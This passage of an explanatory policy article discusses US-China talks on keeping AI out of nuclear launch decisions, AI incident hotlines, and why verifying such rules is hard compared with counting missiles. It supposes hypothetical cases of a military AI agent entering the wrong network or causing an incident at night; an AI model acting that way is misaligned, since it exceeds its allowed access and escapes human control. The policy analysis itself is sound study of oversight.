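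The table compares these results with what Sisson and Jiang proposed.

| Proposal | Public result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI must not decide on nuclear use | The 2024 statement, plus Bessent's account of a broader oral understanding |
| A person must authorize AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command | No specific agreement, though such an attack might count as a "major military operation" |
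| A shared definition of meaningful human control | None |
| A military hotline for AI incidents | Agreement on a general channel for AI incidents, and separate military talks on crisis communication |

It is unclear who would answer the incident channel. China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles, while the United States divides the work among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. If a military agent caused an incident at night, a channel between economic officials might be too slow. The two governments could solve this by connecting the AI channel to the military one, without settling the harder questions about human control.

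Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. The dialogue could begin with officials working through invented cases, such as an AI agent entering the wrong network, and comparing what each side would want to hear in the first ten minutes. They could do this without disclosing their own systems.

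### Checking whether others comply

Arms control has traditionally relied on counting or measuring objects. Kimball proposes a freeze on long-range nuclear launchers partly because countries can check it from a distance. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, and China has about 550, including empty silos. Where satellites are not enough, inspectors can take measurements on the ground. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. The inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads without opening the missiles.

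No comparable measurement exists for AI. Fujimoto and Benz explain that researchers can partly analyze how a model works inside, but the methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept. Software is also easy to copy and change. A government can't hide and rebuild a missile silo overnight, but it could show inspectors a command system without AI and install the AI after they left.

Inspection would also expose secrets, and the stricter rules generally require the more dangerous disclosures.

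| Rule | What an inspector would need to see | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No launch by AI | The whole process that carries out an order | How to block or imitate an order |
| Physical disconnection | All the links between warning and command systems | The design of a command center |
| No AI in targeting | Records of how planners chose targets | The war plan |
| Risk assessment | Test results | Weaknesses in the software |
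| Numerical ceiling | The estimate and its assumptions | Where the system is most likely to fail |
| Published doctrine | The document | Little, but the document does not prove what a government does |
| Hotline | Regular test calls | Almost nothing |

Physical disconnection is the most promising of the restrictive rules, because an inspector can look for a cable without understanding the software. A country could show other countries a demonstration model of its design instead of a working command center. This would help them understand the rule, though it could not prove that the real center followed it.

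Verification matters less for some of these rules than for missile cuts. If one country destroys half its missiles and its rival secretly keeps all of its own, the first country is worse off. But a country that disconnects its warning software from its launch system protects itself from its own mistakes, whatever its rival does. If the rival cheated, both countries would be in danger, but the first would gain nothing by reconnecting its own software. Governments therefore have reason to adopt firebreaks and risk assessments without waiting for a treaty.

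The same reasoning does not apply to a red line against autonomous attacks. A country that keeps its AI agents out of a rival's command system gives up a possible advantage in war, and it would want to know that the rival was doing the same. The victim of a break-in would detect it at least sometimes, but might not be able to tell whether a person had ordered it. A country could therefore break the rule without others being able to prove it.
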